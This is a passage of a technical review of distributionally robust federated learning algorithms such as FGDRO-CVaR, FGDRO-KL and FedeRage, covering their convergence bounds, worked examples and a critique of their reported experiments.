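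Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, instead allow for errors in each client's data. They surround each client's sample with a Wasserstein ball, the set of distributions reachable by moving the examples a limited distance on average. Training then minimises the worst loss over all mixtures of clients and all distributions in their balls. If every client's true distribution lies in its ball, this worst-case loss is at least as high as the model's true expected loss on any mixture of the clients. It exceeds the true loss by at most L(2r + δ), where r is the largest radius, δ bounds the distance between any two clients' true distributions, and L bounds how fast the loss changes as an example moves. More data per client allows smaller balls, which reduces r but not δ.

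Their algorithm, BiDRO-FedAvg, replaces the balls with a penalty on distance. Each client trains on examples shifted to raise their loss, as in the earlier one-machine method of Konti, Shen and colleagues, and the server updates the client weights using DRFA's snapshot. For convex losses, Liu and colleagues prove an error of order T^(−3/8), plus a term that accounts for finding the worst shifts only approximately. With T^(1/8) local steps per round, training takes T^(7/8) rounds. Reducing the first term to ε therefore takes on the order of ε^(−7/3) rounds, somewhat more than DRFA's ε⁻².

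BiDRO-FedAvg was tested on simulated demand data from six markets. The largest market supplied 60% of the training data but only 2.5% of the test cases, and the data within most markets also shifted. With equal numbers of rounds, the mean squared error was 0.0133 for BiDRO-FedAvg, 0.0146 for DRFA, 0.0157 for agnostic federated learning and 0.0321 for federated averaging. Most of the improvement over federated averaging therefore came from guarding against a change in the mix of clients. The further gain over DRFA was less than half the standard deviation across the ten repetitions. When the mix stayed the same as in training, federated averaging had the lowest error.

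## CVaR with groups on separate clients

When the server keeps the client weights, it can update them only when the clients report their losses. The threshold form of CVaR needs less coordination, because a client that knows the threshold s can tell from its own loss, at any local step, whether it is among the K worst. Finding s is difficult, though, because it depends on the losses of all the clients.

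### A threshold from reported losses

An early solution, *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021), recomputes the threshold s in every round. "Superquantile" is another name for CVaR. The server sends the current model to m randomly chosen clients, and each client computes its loss. The threshold is the loss that a share K/N of these clients exceed. The clients then take several gradient steps, and the server averages only the models from clients above the threshold. To keep individual losses private, each client reports only the interval its loss falls into, with random noise added, and a cryptographic protocol shows the server only the totals.

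For nonconvex losses, Pillutla and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient norm of the Moreau envelope is of order 1/√R after R rounds. Reaching a gradient of norm ε therefore takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ rounds. The proof assumes that clients compute exact losses and gradients, which requires a pass over all their data at every local step, and it leaves out the privacy noise.

When only m clients take part, the method minimises the expected CVaR of a random sample of clients. This can differ from the CVaR over all clients by up to B/√(mK/N), where B is the largest possible loss. The difference disappears if every client takes part. For losses between 0 and 1, m = 50 and K/N = 0.1, the bound is 0.45, which is too large to be informative. Pillutla and colleagues consider the bound pessimistic because they obtained useful results with 50 to 100 clients per round and a share of about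 one half.

### FGDRO-CVaR step by step

Guo and Yang's method, FGDRO-CVaR, works with one example at a time and lets the clients adjust the threshold themselves. At the start of a round, every client receives the shared model w and the shared threshold s. It also has a loss tracker u_i, which it carries over from the previous round. Each client then takes I local steps, and each step has three operations:

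1. Draw one example and compute its loss under the client's current model.
2. Replace u_i with (1 − β)u_i + β × (the new loss), where β is between 0 and 1.
3. If u_i is above the client's copy of s, move the model by η against the example's gradient and raise s by η(1 − K/N). Otherwise, leave the model alone and lower s by ηK/N.

After the last step, the server averages the N models and the N thresholds. The trackers stay on the clients.

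If A of the N clients are above the threshold at some step, the average threshold changes by η(A − K)/N, so it rises when A > K and falls when A < K. No machine has to rank the clients or store a vector of weights, and the only extra communication is one number per client.

A server that knows η, I and K/N can use a client's threshold at the end of the round to calculate exactly how many of that client's local steps were above the threshold. Guo and Yang suggest homomorphic encryption, which would let the server average the thresholds without reading any of them.

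### One round with four clients

Suppose four clients have the losses w², (w − 0.2)², (w − 0.8)² and (w − 1)², and K = 2. The round starts at w = 0.2 and s = 0.4, with I = 2, η = 0.1 and β = 0.5. For simplicity, every example on a client has the same loss, and the trackers start at the correct values. Each local step raises or lowers a client's threshold by 0.05.

Clients 1 and 2 have losses of 0.04 and 0, which stay below the threshold. Their models do not change, and their thresholds fall twice, to 0.30.

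Client 3 has a loss of 0.36. At the first step this loss is below the threshold, so the client's model does not change and its threshold falls to 0.35, which is now below the loss. At the second step the client's slope is −1.2, so its model moves to 0.32 and its threshold returns to 0.40.

Client 4 has a loss of 0.64, above the threshold. Its model moves to 0.36 and its threshold rises to 0.45. Its true loss is now 0.41, below the threshold, but its tracker is still above it at 0.52. The client therefore takes another step, which moves its model to 0.488 and raises its threshold to 0.50.

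| Client | Loss at the start | Model after the round | Threshold after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.320 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.302 | 0.375 |

The new shared model is 0.302, which is closer to the CVaR solution of 0.5, and the mean of the two largest losses falls from 0.50 to about 0.37. Clients 1 and 2 send back unchanged models, so the average moves less than it would without them.

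Client 3 also shows a weakness of local thresholds. Between exchanges, each client's threshold rises when that client's loss is above it and falls when the loss is below it. If a round lasts long enough, every threshold ends up fluctuating around its client's loss, and each client updates the model in about K/N of its steps, whatever its rank. The clients then have roughly equal influence, as in average-loss training. To prevent this, η × I must be small. With η = 0.01, I = 100 and K/N = 1/2, a threshold can move by 0.5 in one round, which may be more than the gap between the best and worst clients.

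### The theorem and its proof

Guo and Yang assume that the loss on every example has a slope of at most C and is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. They also assume that the sampled losses and gradients have a variance of at most σ². The smoothness condition excludes networks with ReLUs.

Under these assumptions, with η of order R^(−3/2), β of order 1/R and I of order R, the algorithm's output is close to a point whose squared subgradient norm is of order R^(−1/2). The output is the average of the clients' models and thresholds at a randomly chosen local step. Setting R^(−1/2) equal to ε² gives R = ε⁻⁴ rounds. Each round has I = ε⁻⁴ local steps with one example each, so each client processes ε⁻⁸ examples.

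The proof compares each client's model with an imaginary average model, the mean of all clients' models at the same local step, and combines three estimates.

**Drift between clients.** One local step moves a client's model by at most ηC, so after I local steps no client's model is further than 2ηIC from the average. The thresholds also drift apart by at most order ηI.

**Tracker error.** Each step multiplies the squared error of a tracker by about 1 − β and adds three new errors:

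2β²σ² + 4βη²I²C² + (3C²/β) × (squared movement of the average model).

The first comes from sampling noise, the second from measuring the client's loss at its own model instead of the average model, and the third from the tracker's lag behind a moving target. Over a long run, these errors settle at about 1/β times their size. Since the average model moves by at most ηC per step, a tracker's typical unsquared error is of order √β + ηI + η/β. An error in the initial tracker values adds a term that is no larger.

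**Moreau envelope.** As in the proof for SONX, the single-machine method, the envelope shrinks at each step by an amount proportional to its squared gradient, apart from the errors above. Here the envelope is a function of both w and s. Summing over all R × I steps bounds the average squared gradient by a multiple of

1/(ηRI) + √β + η/β + ηI,

plus smaller terms.

For the total to be of order ε², each term must be of order ε². The tracker's noise requires β = ε⁴, and its lag then requires η = ε⁶. The first term requires R × I = ε⁻⁸ steps in total. The drift term allows at most I = ε⁻⁴ steps per round, and using that maximum gives R = ε⁻⁴ rounds.

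In this analysis, a more accurate tracker could reduce the number of examples but not the number of rounds. The first and last terms alone require 1/(ηI) to be at least ε⁻² and R to be at least ε⁻² times that, so R is at least ε⁻⁴ for any β. SONX's correction for lag might reduce the number of examples, but Guo and Yang avoid it because of its extra overhead.

At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, FGDRO-CVaR needs 10⁴ rounds and 10⁸ examples per client, while DRFA needs 10¹² rounds. SONX with its correction, run across the clients with communication at every step, needs 10⁶ rounds but only 10⁶ examples per client.

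### The factor N/K

These figures flatter FGDRO-CVaR, because the factor K/N in Guo and Yang's objective makes a given ε easier to reach.

The theorem doesn't rule out any model if ε is at least K/N. When the threshold s is higher than every client's loss, no client affects the model, so the gradient with respect to w is zero and the slope in s is K/N. The whole gradient then has norm K/N, which makes any model ε-stationary. This is the case with 100 clients, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, for example. The algorithm would not stay at such a point, because the threshold would fall, but the theorem excludes the point only if ε is smaller than K/N.

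To reach accuracy δ on the unscaled mean of the K largest losses, one has to set ε = δK/N. Substituting this into the theorem gives

(N/K)⁴ δ⁻⁴ rounds and (N/K)⁸ δ⁻⁸ examples per client.

With 100 clients, K = 10 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 10⁸ rounds and 10¹⁶ examples. Doubling the number of clients at fixed K multiplies the rounds by 16 and the examples by 256.

At K = 1, the objective is the worst client's loss, which DRFA and AFL-BR also minimise. AFL-BR is the method of Bai and colleagues that restarts the server's weights in blocks. The table shows the number of rounds for δ = 0.1, without constants. The last row is the superquantile method with every client taking part. Its bound applies directly to the unscaled objective and has no factor of N/K.

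| Method | Rounds, 4 clients | Rounds, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| DRFA, local steps | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² |
| AFL-BR | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| FGDRO-CVaR | 3 × 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| Superquantile method, exact losses and gradients | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |

With 100 clients, FGDRO-CVaR's advantage over DRFA shrinks from a factor of 10⁸ to two, and AFL-BR needs about 500 times fewer rounds than FGDRO-CVaR. FGDRO-CVaR has a better bound than AFL-BR only when δ is below about √(log N)/N, which is 0.02 for 100 clients and 0.29 for four. It always needs more examples than AFL-BR, whose clients use one per round. Even with four clients, FGDRO-CVaR needs about 7 × 10¹² examples and AFL-BR about 2 × 10⁸.

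The factor (N/K)⁴ may be an artefact of the proof, which allows for all N clients being above the threshold at once. If only about K are, the average model moves more slowly and the objective curves less, so a proof for the unscaled objective might give a weaker dependence on N/K. For now, the published theorem supports FGDRO-CVaR mainly when K is a sizeable share of N, as with four hospitals and K = 2.

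Guo and Yang's comparison of bounds leaves out the superquantile method, which had already reached ε⁻⁴ rounds in 2021. FGDRO-CVaR's advance is that it needs only one example per local step, which matters for clients with large datasets or a continuous supply of new data. For a phone with 1,000 examples, a full pass takes little computation. With one local step in each of 10⁴ rounds, the superquantile method would process 10⁷ examples, counting repeats, fewer than FGDRO-CVaR's 10⁸ even before the correction for N/K.

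### Full participation and plain gradient steps

Every client takes part in every round of FGDRO-CVaR, as in AFL-BR. The threshold selects only which clients contribute to the model update, although Guo and Yang describe it as selecting participants. A client below the threshold still has to draw examples, update its tracker and return its threshold, because otherwise the average threshold would be wrong. If the server skipped absent clients, their trackers would reflect an old model when they returned, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

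Guo and Yang also give no proof for Adam-type steps with CVaR, although they give one for the KL form. The obstacle is again the kink, which makes averages of past subgradients unreliable. Smoothing the kink, as SONEX does on one machine, might work here too, but it would add another parameter to choose.

### When the server does not know who will take part

Rahimi and Kalogerias consider clients that reach the server with unknown and unequal probabilities. A phone with a poor connection, for example, may get through in one round out of a hundred. If the server averages the models that arrive, frequent participants dominate the result. They show that with exactly M clients per round, this averaging minimises Σ_i p_i ℓ_i(w), where p_i is client i's probability of taking part divided by M. For convex losses, the error after T rounds is of order 1/√T.

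Their method, FedeRage, reduces this imbalance without estimating the probabilities. It minimises

(1 − γ) × (mean batch loss) + γ × (mean loss over the worst share α of batches),

where γ is between 0 and 1 and clients count in proportion to p_i. The local step resembles that of FGDRO-CVaR. Each client compares the loss of a small batch with its own copy of a threshold, and multiplies the gradient by (1 − γ) + γ/α if the loss is at or above the threshold, or by 1 − γ if it is below. The server averages the models and thresholds of the clients that get through.

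FedeRage needs no loss tracker, because its objective applies CVaR to the batch losses themselves and not to each client's mean loss.

For convex losses with bounded gradient noise, Rahimi and Kalogerias prove an error of order κ/√T, where

κ = (1 − γ) + γ/α.

They call κ the "price of risk aversion". The bound on the error is proportional to κ, so the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given error grows as κ². With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, κ is 5.5 and the bound on the number of rounds is about 30 times that for plain averaging. For the values they recommend, γ from 0.1 to 0.5 and α from 0.01 to 0.1, κ ranges from 1.9 to 50.5. Training need not slow down that much, because κ only scales an upper bound.

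The same factor limits how much the method can help a client that rarely participates. CVaR can raise the weight of any batch by a factor of at most 1/α, so client i's total weight can't exceed κp_i. Suppose three of 30 clients get through in each round, and one client gets through in only 1% of rounds. Its p_i is 0.33%, and with κ = 5.5 its weight is at most 1.8%, about half of an equal share. A client that never gets through has no protection. FGDRO-CVaR can give any client a weight of 1/K, but only because every client is always present.

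In the experiments, 30 clients each held images from at most two classes, and three clients took part in each round. In the skewed setting, the three clients with the rarest classes took part only sporadically. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after 10,000 rounds, averaged over five runs. SCAFFOLD corrects client drift by exchanging a second vector as large as the model.

| Dataset | Participation | Federated averaging | SCAFFOLD | FedeRage |
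|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | equal | 79.5 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| MNIST (digits) | skewed | 78.2 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | equal | 75.1 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | skewed | 61.8 | 77.4 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | equal | 51.4 | 51.2 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | skewed | 50.6 | 50.6 | 56.3 |

On Fashion-MNIST, skewed participation lowered accuracy by 13 points for federated averaging and 7 for SCAFFOLD, but by almost nothing for FedeRage. A plot of accuracy by client shows that FedeRage also remained accurate on the three clients that rarely participated, while SCAFFOLD did badly on them. On CIFAR-10, FedeRage's lead of about six points was nearly the same with and without skewed participation, so most of it must come from something else, perhaps the extra weight on difficult batches.

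Rahimi and Kalogerias did not test any method that trains for the worst clients, so their results don't show whether CVaR over batches protects clients as well as CVaR over client losses would. They leave a guarantee for nonconvex losses to future work.

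## KL regularisation across clients, and how it compared with CVaR in tests

The KL form has no threshold at which a client drops out, so its objective has no kinks. Guo and Yang use this in a second algorithm, FGDRO-KL, which needs on the order of ε⁻³ communication rounds, compared with ε⁻⁴ for FGDRO-CVaR. They tested both on five datasets, and neither was consistently better.

### How one client's weight depends on the others

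For N clients, the KL objective is F = λ log g, where

g(w) = (1/N) Σ_j exp(ℓ_j(w)/λ).

By the chain rule, the gradient of F is λ/g times the gradient of g. Each term of g contributes exp(ℓ_i/λ)/λ times the client's own gradient, so λ cancels:

∇F = (1/N) Σ_i [exp(ℓ_i/λ)/g] ∇ℓ_i.

The expression in brackets is client i's multiplier. It equals N times the client's KL weight, so the multipliers average 1. Its numerator depends only on the client's own loss, but the normaliser g in its denominator depends on every client's loss.

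In the earlier example with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 and λ = 0.5, the normaliser is 7.46 and the multipliers are 0.20, 0.30, 0.81 and 2.69. If the last client's loss falls to 0.9, the normaliser falls to 3.95 and the third client's multiplier rises from 0.81 to 1.53, although its own loss hasn't changed. This change can't be detected from the third client's own data, but the client can compute its new multiplier from its own loss and the single number g, without knowing each of the other losses.

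Small batches bias the KL weights, as they do for CVaR. Suppose a client's examples have a loss of 0 or 2 equally often, so its mean loss is 1, and λ is again 0.5. The correct numerator is e² ≈ 7.4. An algorithm that puts the losses of single examples into the exponential gets 27.8 on average, while one that uses the mean loss of a batch gets 9.0 with batches of ten and 7.5 with batches of a hundred.

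### KL methods on one machine

*An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Qi, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents an early KL method for neural networks that weights individual examples instead of groups. The normaliser is the mean of exp(ℓ(w; z)/λ) over examples z. One random example gives an unbiased estimate of this mean, so the only bias comes from dividing by the estimate. The paper's algorithm, COVER, keeps running estimates of the normaliser and its gradient, corrects both for the latest change in the model, and updates the model using the gradient estimate divided by the normaliser estimate.

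COVER needs on the order of ε⁻³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a gradient of norm ε, and its batches can stay small. (The paper gives the exponent as −3/2 because its ε bounds the squared norm.) The proof assumes bounded losses that vary smoothly with w in the mean-square sense. Qi and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for objectives that also satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the gap between F and its minimum, for some μ > 0. This rules out plateaus and poor local minima. Under this condition, a restarted version of COVER brings F within ε of its minimum using on the order of 1/(με) examples. On about 265,000 images, it trained more than twice as fast as the methods they compared it with.

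Weighting individual examples can favour a different group from weighting whole groups. Suppose again that every example in one group has a loss of 1, and that in a second group of the same size, half the examples have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 1.8. With λ = 0.5, the group version gives the first group 55% of the weight because its mean loss is higher. The example version gives it only 28%, because the exponential gives much more weight to the examples with a loss of 1.8.

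For groups, the exponential is applied to each group's mean loss, so an algorithm must track that loss for every group. The logarithm is increasing, so dropping it doesn't change where the minimum is, and it leaves a mean of smooth functions of the group losses. *Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Stochastic Optimization* (2022) gives an algorithm for such problems, SOX, which keeps a moving average of each group's loss and another of the overall gradient. SOX avoids the unrealistically large batches of an earlier method.

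SOX needs on the order of Nε⁻⁴ examples. The method that introduced the MSVR correction needs on the order of Nε⁻³, but only if the sampled losses and gradients also vary smoothly in the mean-square sense. Both methods require smooth group losses and a smooth outer function. CVaR's outer function has a corner, so Hu and colleagues had to analyse it separately and obtained ε⁻⁶.

*Solving Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization via Multi-block-Single-probe Estimator* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made these methods easier to use. The earlier step sizes depend on constants that nobody knows for a neural network, such as how fast the gradients change. The new versions remove this dependence by dividing each step by the length of the estimated gradient, and they keep the same orders of Nε⁻⁴ under ordinary smoothness and Nε⁻³ under mean-square smoothness. Jiang and colleagues also remove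 the factor N for some problems, but only if the outer function's derivative is linear. KL keeps the factor because the derivative of an exponential isn't linear.

They also describe a correction for a tracker's lag that needs less computation. It estimates how much each batch's loss changed between the previous model and the current one by multiplying the batch's gradient, which the algorithm needs anyway, by the latest change in w. This avoids computing the loss a second time under the previous model.

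### Doing without the normaliser

Dropping the logarithm also simplifies training across machines. Ben Issaid, Elgabli and Bennis (2022) use this in *DR-DSGD* to train without a server. Each device takes a gradient step and then averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network. The objective is the mean of exp(ℓ_i/λ), so a device only has to multiply its gradient by exp(batch loss/λ)/λ, which it can calculate on its own. The ratio between any two devices' weights is the same as in the KL form.

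Without a normaliser, however, the overall step size varies with the losses. In the four-client example, the multipliers now average 14.9. If training reduces all the losses to a tenth of their size, the average falls to 2.3, so the model moves less than a sixth as far for gradients of the same size.

The convergence proof requires λ to be greater than 1, so if two devices' losses differ by 1, the worse one gets less than e (about 2.7) times the weight of the other. The KL value can also be more than log N below the largest loss (2.3 for ten devices). For losses of ordinary size, the theorem covers only mild reweighting.

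Ben Issaid and colleagues report that the method raised accuracy on the worst device's data by up to 10% compared with ordinary decentralised training. It reached a given worst-device accuracy in up to 20 times fewer rounds, and it reduced the variance of accuracy across devices by up to 60% without lowering average accuracy.

DR-DSGD puts the batch loss straight into the exponential, without a loss tracker, so it needs large batches. Guo and Yang put the required batch size at order ε⁻², which makes the squared error of the batch loss of order ε². They list totals of ε⁻³ rounds and ε⁻⁶ examples per client. These figures are consistent only if clients take about 1/ε local steps between exchanges, but the published algorithm communicates after every step. Its published rate after T steps is of order 1/√(NT) + N/T. If this bounds the squared gradient norm, as is usual, it implies about ε⁻⁴/N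 rounds for small ε.

### One round of FGDRO-KL

FGDRO-KL keeps the logarithm and estimates the normaliser. At the start of a round, the server sends every client the shared model w, a shared estimate v of the normaliser, and a shared moving average m of the gradient. Each client also has its own loss tracker u_i from the previous round. It then takes I local steps, each with five operations:

1. Draw one example and compute its loss and gradient under the client's current model.
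2. Replace u_i with (1 − β₁)u_i + β₁ × (the loss).
3. Replace the client's v with (1 − β₂)v + β₂ exp(u_i/λ).
4. Replace the client's m with (1 − β₃)m + β₃ × [exp(u_i/λ)/v] × (the gradient).
5. Subtract ηm from the client's model.

After the last step, the server averages the models, the normalisers and the gradient averages. The trackers stay on the clients. The published pseudocode gives the numerator in the fourth operation as exp(u_i), without λ. This is evidently a slip, since the gradient formula and the proof both include λ.

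The normaliser is a single number, but m is as large as the model, so each message is about twice the size of one in federated averaging. FGDRO-CVaR adds only its threshold to each message. Comparing the methods only by number of rounds leaves out this difference in message size.

The normaliser has the same weakness as CVaR's local threshold. Between exchanges, each client has only its own losses, so its copy of v, the multiplier's denominator, moves towards its own numerator, exp(u_i/λ). If a round lasts long enough, every multiplier approaches 1 and the clients return to average-loss training. In the four-client example, if the losses stay constant during a round of 32 local steps, the worst client's multiplier falls from 2.69 to 1.02 with β₂ = 0.1, but only to 1.84 with β₂ = 0.01.

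The theorem avoids this problem by making β₂ × I shrink with ε. In their experiments, Guo and Yang used rounds of 32 steps and chose the β values from 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. At every value except 0.01, most of the reweighting would disappear before each round ended.

### Where ε⁻³ rounds and ε⁻⁴ examples come from

Suppose all three β values are of the same order, β. Leaving out constants, the average squared gradient norm over all R × I steps is at most

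1/(ηRI) + β + β²I² + η.

The first term shrinks as training progresses. The second comes from sampling noise in the running estimates, and the third from drift between clients, whose gradient averages can move apart by at most order βI within a round. The last comes from the curvature of the objective.

For the total to be of order ε², β and η can each be of order ε². The first term then requires R × I = ε⁻⁴ steps. The drift term requires βI to be at most ε, so a round can have ε⁻¹ local steps, and the number of rounds is R = ε⁻³. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, each client runs 1,000 rounds of 10 steps and uses 10,000 examples. All clients together use Nε⁻⁴ examples, the same order as SOX on one machine.

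FGDRO-CVaR needs β of order ε⁴ and η of order ε⁶. These differ from the KL version's settings partly because a small error in a KL tracker causes only a proportionally small error in the gradient. Its effect on the squared gradient norm is therefore of order β, whereas at CVaR's kink the proof has to use the unsquared tracker error, which is of order √β. The other reason is that the trackers lag behind the model. Near a stationary point of a smooth objective, the averaged gradient is small, so the model changes slowly and the lag shrinks. Near a kink, the subgradients can stay large however close the model is to the solution, so the lag can persist.

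One step of the published proof bounds the effect of a tracker's latest change by a noise term that is too large to give the stated rate. The result still seems to hold, because a tracker changes by at most β times the largest possible loss in one step, and using this bound directly gives a small enough term.

### Bounded losses and an exponential constant

The theorem assumes that the loss on every example lies between 0 and some C₀. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and language models, has no upper limit, so in principle one has to cap it. The assumption is still common. Qi and colleagues use it to limit the slopes of the exponential and the logarithm. *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which combines a KL penalty on single examples with differential privacy, also assumes bounded losses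 and fixes λ in advance.

The bound C₀ on the loss matters because Guo and Yang's proof multiplies several squared errors by the square of exp(C₀/λ). With C₀ = 1.5, that square is about 400 at λ = 0.5 and about 10¹³ at λ = 0.1. For a language model, exp(C₀/λ) is large even at λ = 1. A uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of log 50,257 ≈ 10.8, and setting C₀ to that value makes exp(C₀/λ) equal to 50,257.

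These figures probably overstate the difficulty. The true multiplier exp(ℓ_i/λ)/g cannot exceed N, because g contains the client's own exponential divided by N. The proof separately bounds the numerator by exp(C₀/λ) and the denominator by 1, so it does not use this relation.

The constant still makes it misleading to compare ε⁻³ rounds for KL with ε⁻⁴ for CVaR. The KL rate holds for a fixed λ, whereas a guarantee within ε of the largest client loss requires λ = ε/log N, and then

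exp(C₀/λ) = N^(C₀/ε).

With 17 clients, C₀ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 17¹⁰, or about 2 × 10¹². The number of rounds would then grow exponentially in 1/ε. A tighter proof might replace the exponential with constants that grow only as 1/λ, as the objective's smoothness constant does. The KL form would then resemble the smoothed CVaR problem that SONEX solves in O(ε⁻⁵) steps, and would lose much of its apparent advantage.

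The two theorems also use different measures of accuracy. The KL theorem guarantees an ε-stationary point, while the CVaR theorem guarantees only a nearly ε-stationary point of an objective scaled down by K/N.

### Adam steps on the clients

In a third algorithm, FGDRO-KL-Adam, each client also keeps a moving average q of the squared weighted gradients, one entry per parameter. It replaces the step ηm with

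ηm/(√q + τ),

calculated separately for each parameter, where τ is a small positive constant. The server averages q along with the rest, so each message is about three times as large as in federated averaging. An earlier method, FedAdam, uses Adam only on the server and leaves the clients with plain gradient steps.

Guo and Yang prove the same bounds for this version, on the order of ε⁻³ rounds and ε⁻⁴ examples per client. The proof treats √q + τ as a number between τ and G + τ, where G bounds the gradient estimates. Its bound on the squared gradient norm grows with (G + τ)/τ, which is about 10⁸ when G = 1 and τ = 10⁻⁸, a typical setting for Adam. If the smoothness constant is 1, the proof also requires a step size of at most about τ², or 10⁻¹⁶.

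Adam's division can also undo the reweighting. If a client's multiplier is 2.69 and its gradient stays at 1, both m and √q settle at 2.69, so the step is η. A client with a multiplier of 0.20 and the same gradient takes the same step. The weights therefore matter most early in a round, while the clients still rely on the shared averages. As rounds get longer, this method comes closer to local Adam without reweighting.

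### The tests

Guo and Yang used data that divides naturally, such as by hospital or web source, and put all the data from each source on a single client.

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | predict text | 17, one per source | GPT-2 |
| CivilComments | recognise toxic comments | 4, by toxicity and whether the comment mentions "Black" | DistilBERT |
| Camelyon17 | find tumours in microscope images | 3, one per hospital | DenseNet-121 |
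| iWildCam2020 | recognise animals | 8, holding data from 243 camera traps | ResNet-50 |
| PovertyMap | predict regional poverty | 13, one per region | ResNet-50 |

The clients exchanged models every 32 local steps and used batches of 32 examples. Training took 200,000 local steps on the Pile and 20,000 on the other datasets. Each method ran three times with different random seeds, and the table gives the mean scores. Higher scores are better except on the Pile, where the score is log-perplexity (the mean loss per token) on the worst source.

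| Method | Pile, worst loss | CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | Camelyon17, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 | PovertyMap, worst correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 8.09 | 0.642 | 0.872 | 0.496 | 0.730 |
| FedAdam | 7.24 | 0.657 | 0.949 | 0.357 | 0.729 |
| DRFA | 8.01 | 0.633 | 0.830 | 0.420 | 0.707 |
| DR-DSGD | 8.02 | 0.627 | 0.927 | 0.316 | 0.716 |
| FGDRO-CVaR | 8.15 | 0.669 | 0.867 | 0.508 | 0.744 |
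| FGDRO-KL | 7.93 | 0.692 | 0.924 | 0.520 | 0.725 |
| FGDRO-KL-Adam | 3.61 | 0.663 | 0.940 | 0.449 | 0.783 |

They also tested SCAFFOLD and FedProx, two methods for clients with dissimilar data, but neither had the best score on any dataset.

The methods succeeded most clearly on CivilComments, where CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over federated averaging and KL raised it by 5.1. The spread between runs was about 0.2 points or less. KL also raised average accuracy from 76.4% to 77.3%, but CVaR lowered it slightly, to 75.7%. The CVaR result contradicts Guo and Yang's general statement that their methods improve the worst case without hurting the average.

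Even on CivilComments, the source of the gain is uncertain. The largest client has 36 times as many examples as the smallest. If the version of federated averaging used in the comparison weights clients by size, as the original does, giving them equal weights might produce part of the improvement. The comparison has no equal-weight control to test this. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that equal sampling did at least as well as group DRO on CivilComments, though they trained on one machine and used different groups.

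### The Pile result and local Adam

On the Pile, the KL method reduced the worst source's loss from 8.09 to 3.61 when the clients used Adam. This lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from about 3,200 to 37. Without Adam, the KL method reduced the loss only to 7.93. CVaR did slightly worse than federated averaging.

Transformers such as GPT-2 are hard to train with plain gradient steps, and Chen and colleagues had left SONX out of a Transformer experiment for that reason. Every method without Adam on the clients ended with a worst loss above 7, so these methods had hardly learned to predict text from the worst source. The average loss followed the same pattern, at 6.79 for federated averaging, 6.66 for KL and 2.65 for KL with Adam. If the gain came mainly from reweighting the sources, much of it should also appear without Adam.

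Separating the effect of the KL weights from that of Adam requires a comparison with local Adam without reweighting. Guo and Yang implemented this control as LocalAdam and found that it outperformed FedAdam. But they show its results only in a plot, so the two effects can't be separated from the main tables. On CivilComments, where plain gradient steps trained the network adequately, adding Adam to the KL method lowered worst-group accuracy from 69.2% to 66.3%.

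The procedure on the Pile also differed from the algorithms in the theorems. Following DoReMi, the FGDRO methods trained for 20,000 steps to set the source weights, then kept them fixed. Nine-tenths of the training therefore minimised the average loss on a fixed mix of sources. For the versions without Adam, the weights came from models that had learned very little.

### Scores that do not measure the worst client

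Group DRO is meant to protect performance on any mixture of the training groups, but most of the test scores don't measure that. Camelyon17's score is the accuracy at one hospital left out of training, and PovertyMap's is the correlation in the worst of five new regions. Macro F1 on iWildCam gives every animal species equal weight, however rare, but doesn't single out the worst client or camera. CivilComments does score the worst group, but from 16 test groups rather than the four clients used in training. Only the Pile score measures the worst of the groups that the clients represented, and there CVaR did worse than federated averaging.

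Guo and Yang also aim for good performance on clients that took no part in training, so it makes sense to test on new hospitals and regions. But no theorem connects performance there with the worst training client's loss, so a good result may come from something other than reducing that loss. On Camelyon17, where the three clients had equal amounts of data, FedAdam scored highest without any reweighting. CVaR scored slightly below federated averaging, and DRFA, which trains for the worst client, scored lowest.

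Comparing DR-DSGD with FGDRO-KL is more informative about the algorithms, because both use KL weights. They scored almost the same on Camelyon17 (0.927 for DR-DSGD and 0.924 for FGDRO-KL), but FGDRO-KL scored higher on iWildCam (0.520 against 0.316) and CivilComments (0.692 against 0.627). This is some evidence that loss trackers and a normaliser help, but FGDRO-KL also averages its gradients, and no experiment changes one of these parts at a time.

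The small gains on iWildCam are doubtful. Guo and Yang report that both CVaR and KL beat federated averaging there with more than 95% confidence. The scores with their spreads are 0.508 ± 0.017 for CVaR, 0.520 ± 0.024 for KL and 0.496 ± 0.013 for federated averaging. Neither difference would be significant in an ordinary t-test with three runs per method. They might be in a test that compares runs with the same seed, but Guo and Yang don't say which test they used.

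### Missing settings and a test with 100 clients

Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the values of K and λ, which determine how much the methods reweight. On Camelyon17, K = 1 would mean training for the worst hospital, and K = 3 would mean training for the plain average of all three. A large λ would make KL almost the same as equal weighting. Without these values, nobody can repeat the experiments exactly or tell whether KL beat CVaR because of its form or because it reweighted less.

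The FGDRO methods also took longer than federated averaging for the same number of local steps. KL took 17% longer on the Pile (34.9 hours compared with 29.8) and 58% longer on Camelyon17 (7.2 hours compared with 4.6). In a separate test on Camelyon17, longer rounds did not noticeably reduce accuracy for CVaR or for KL with Adam.

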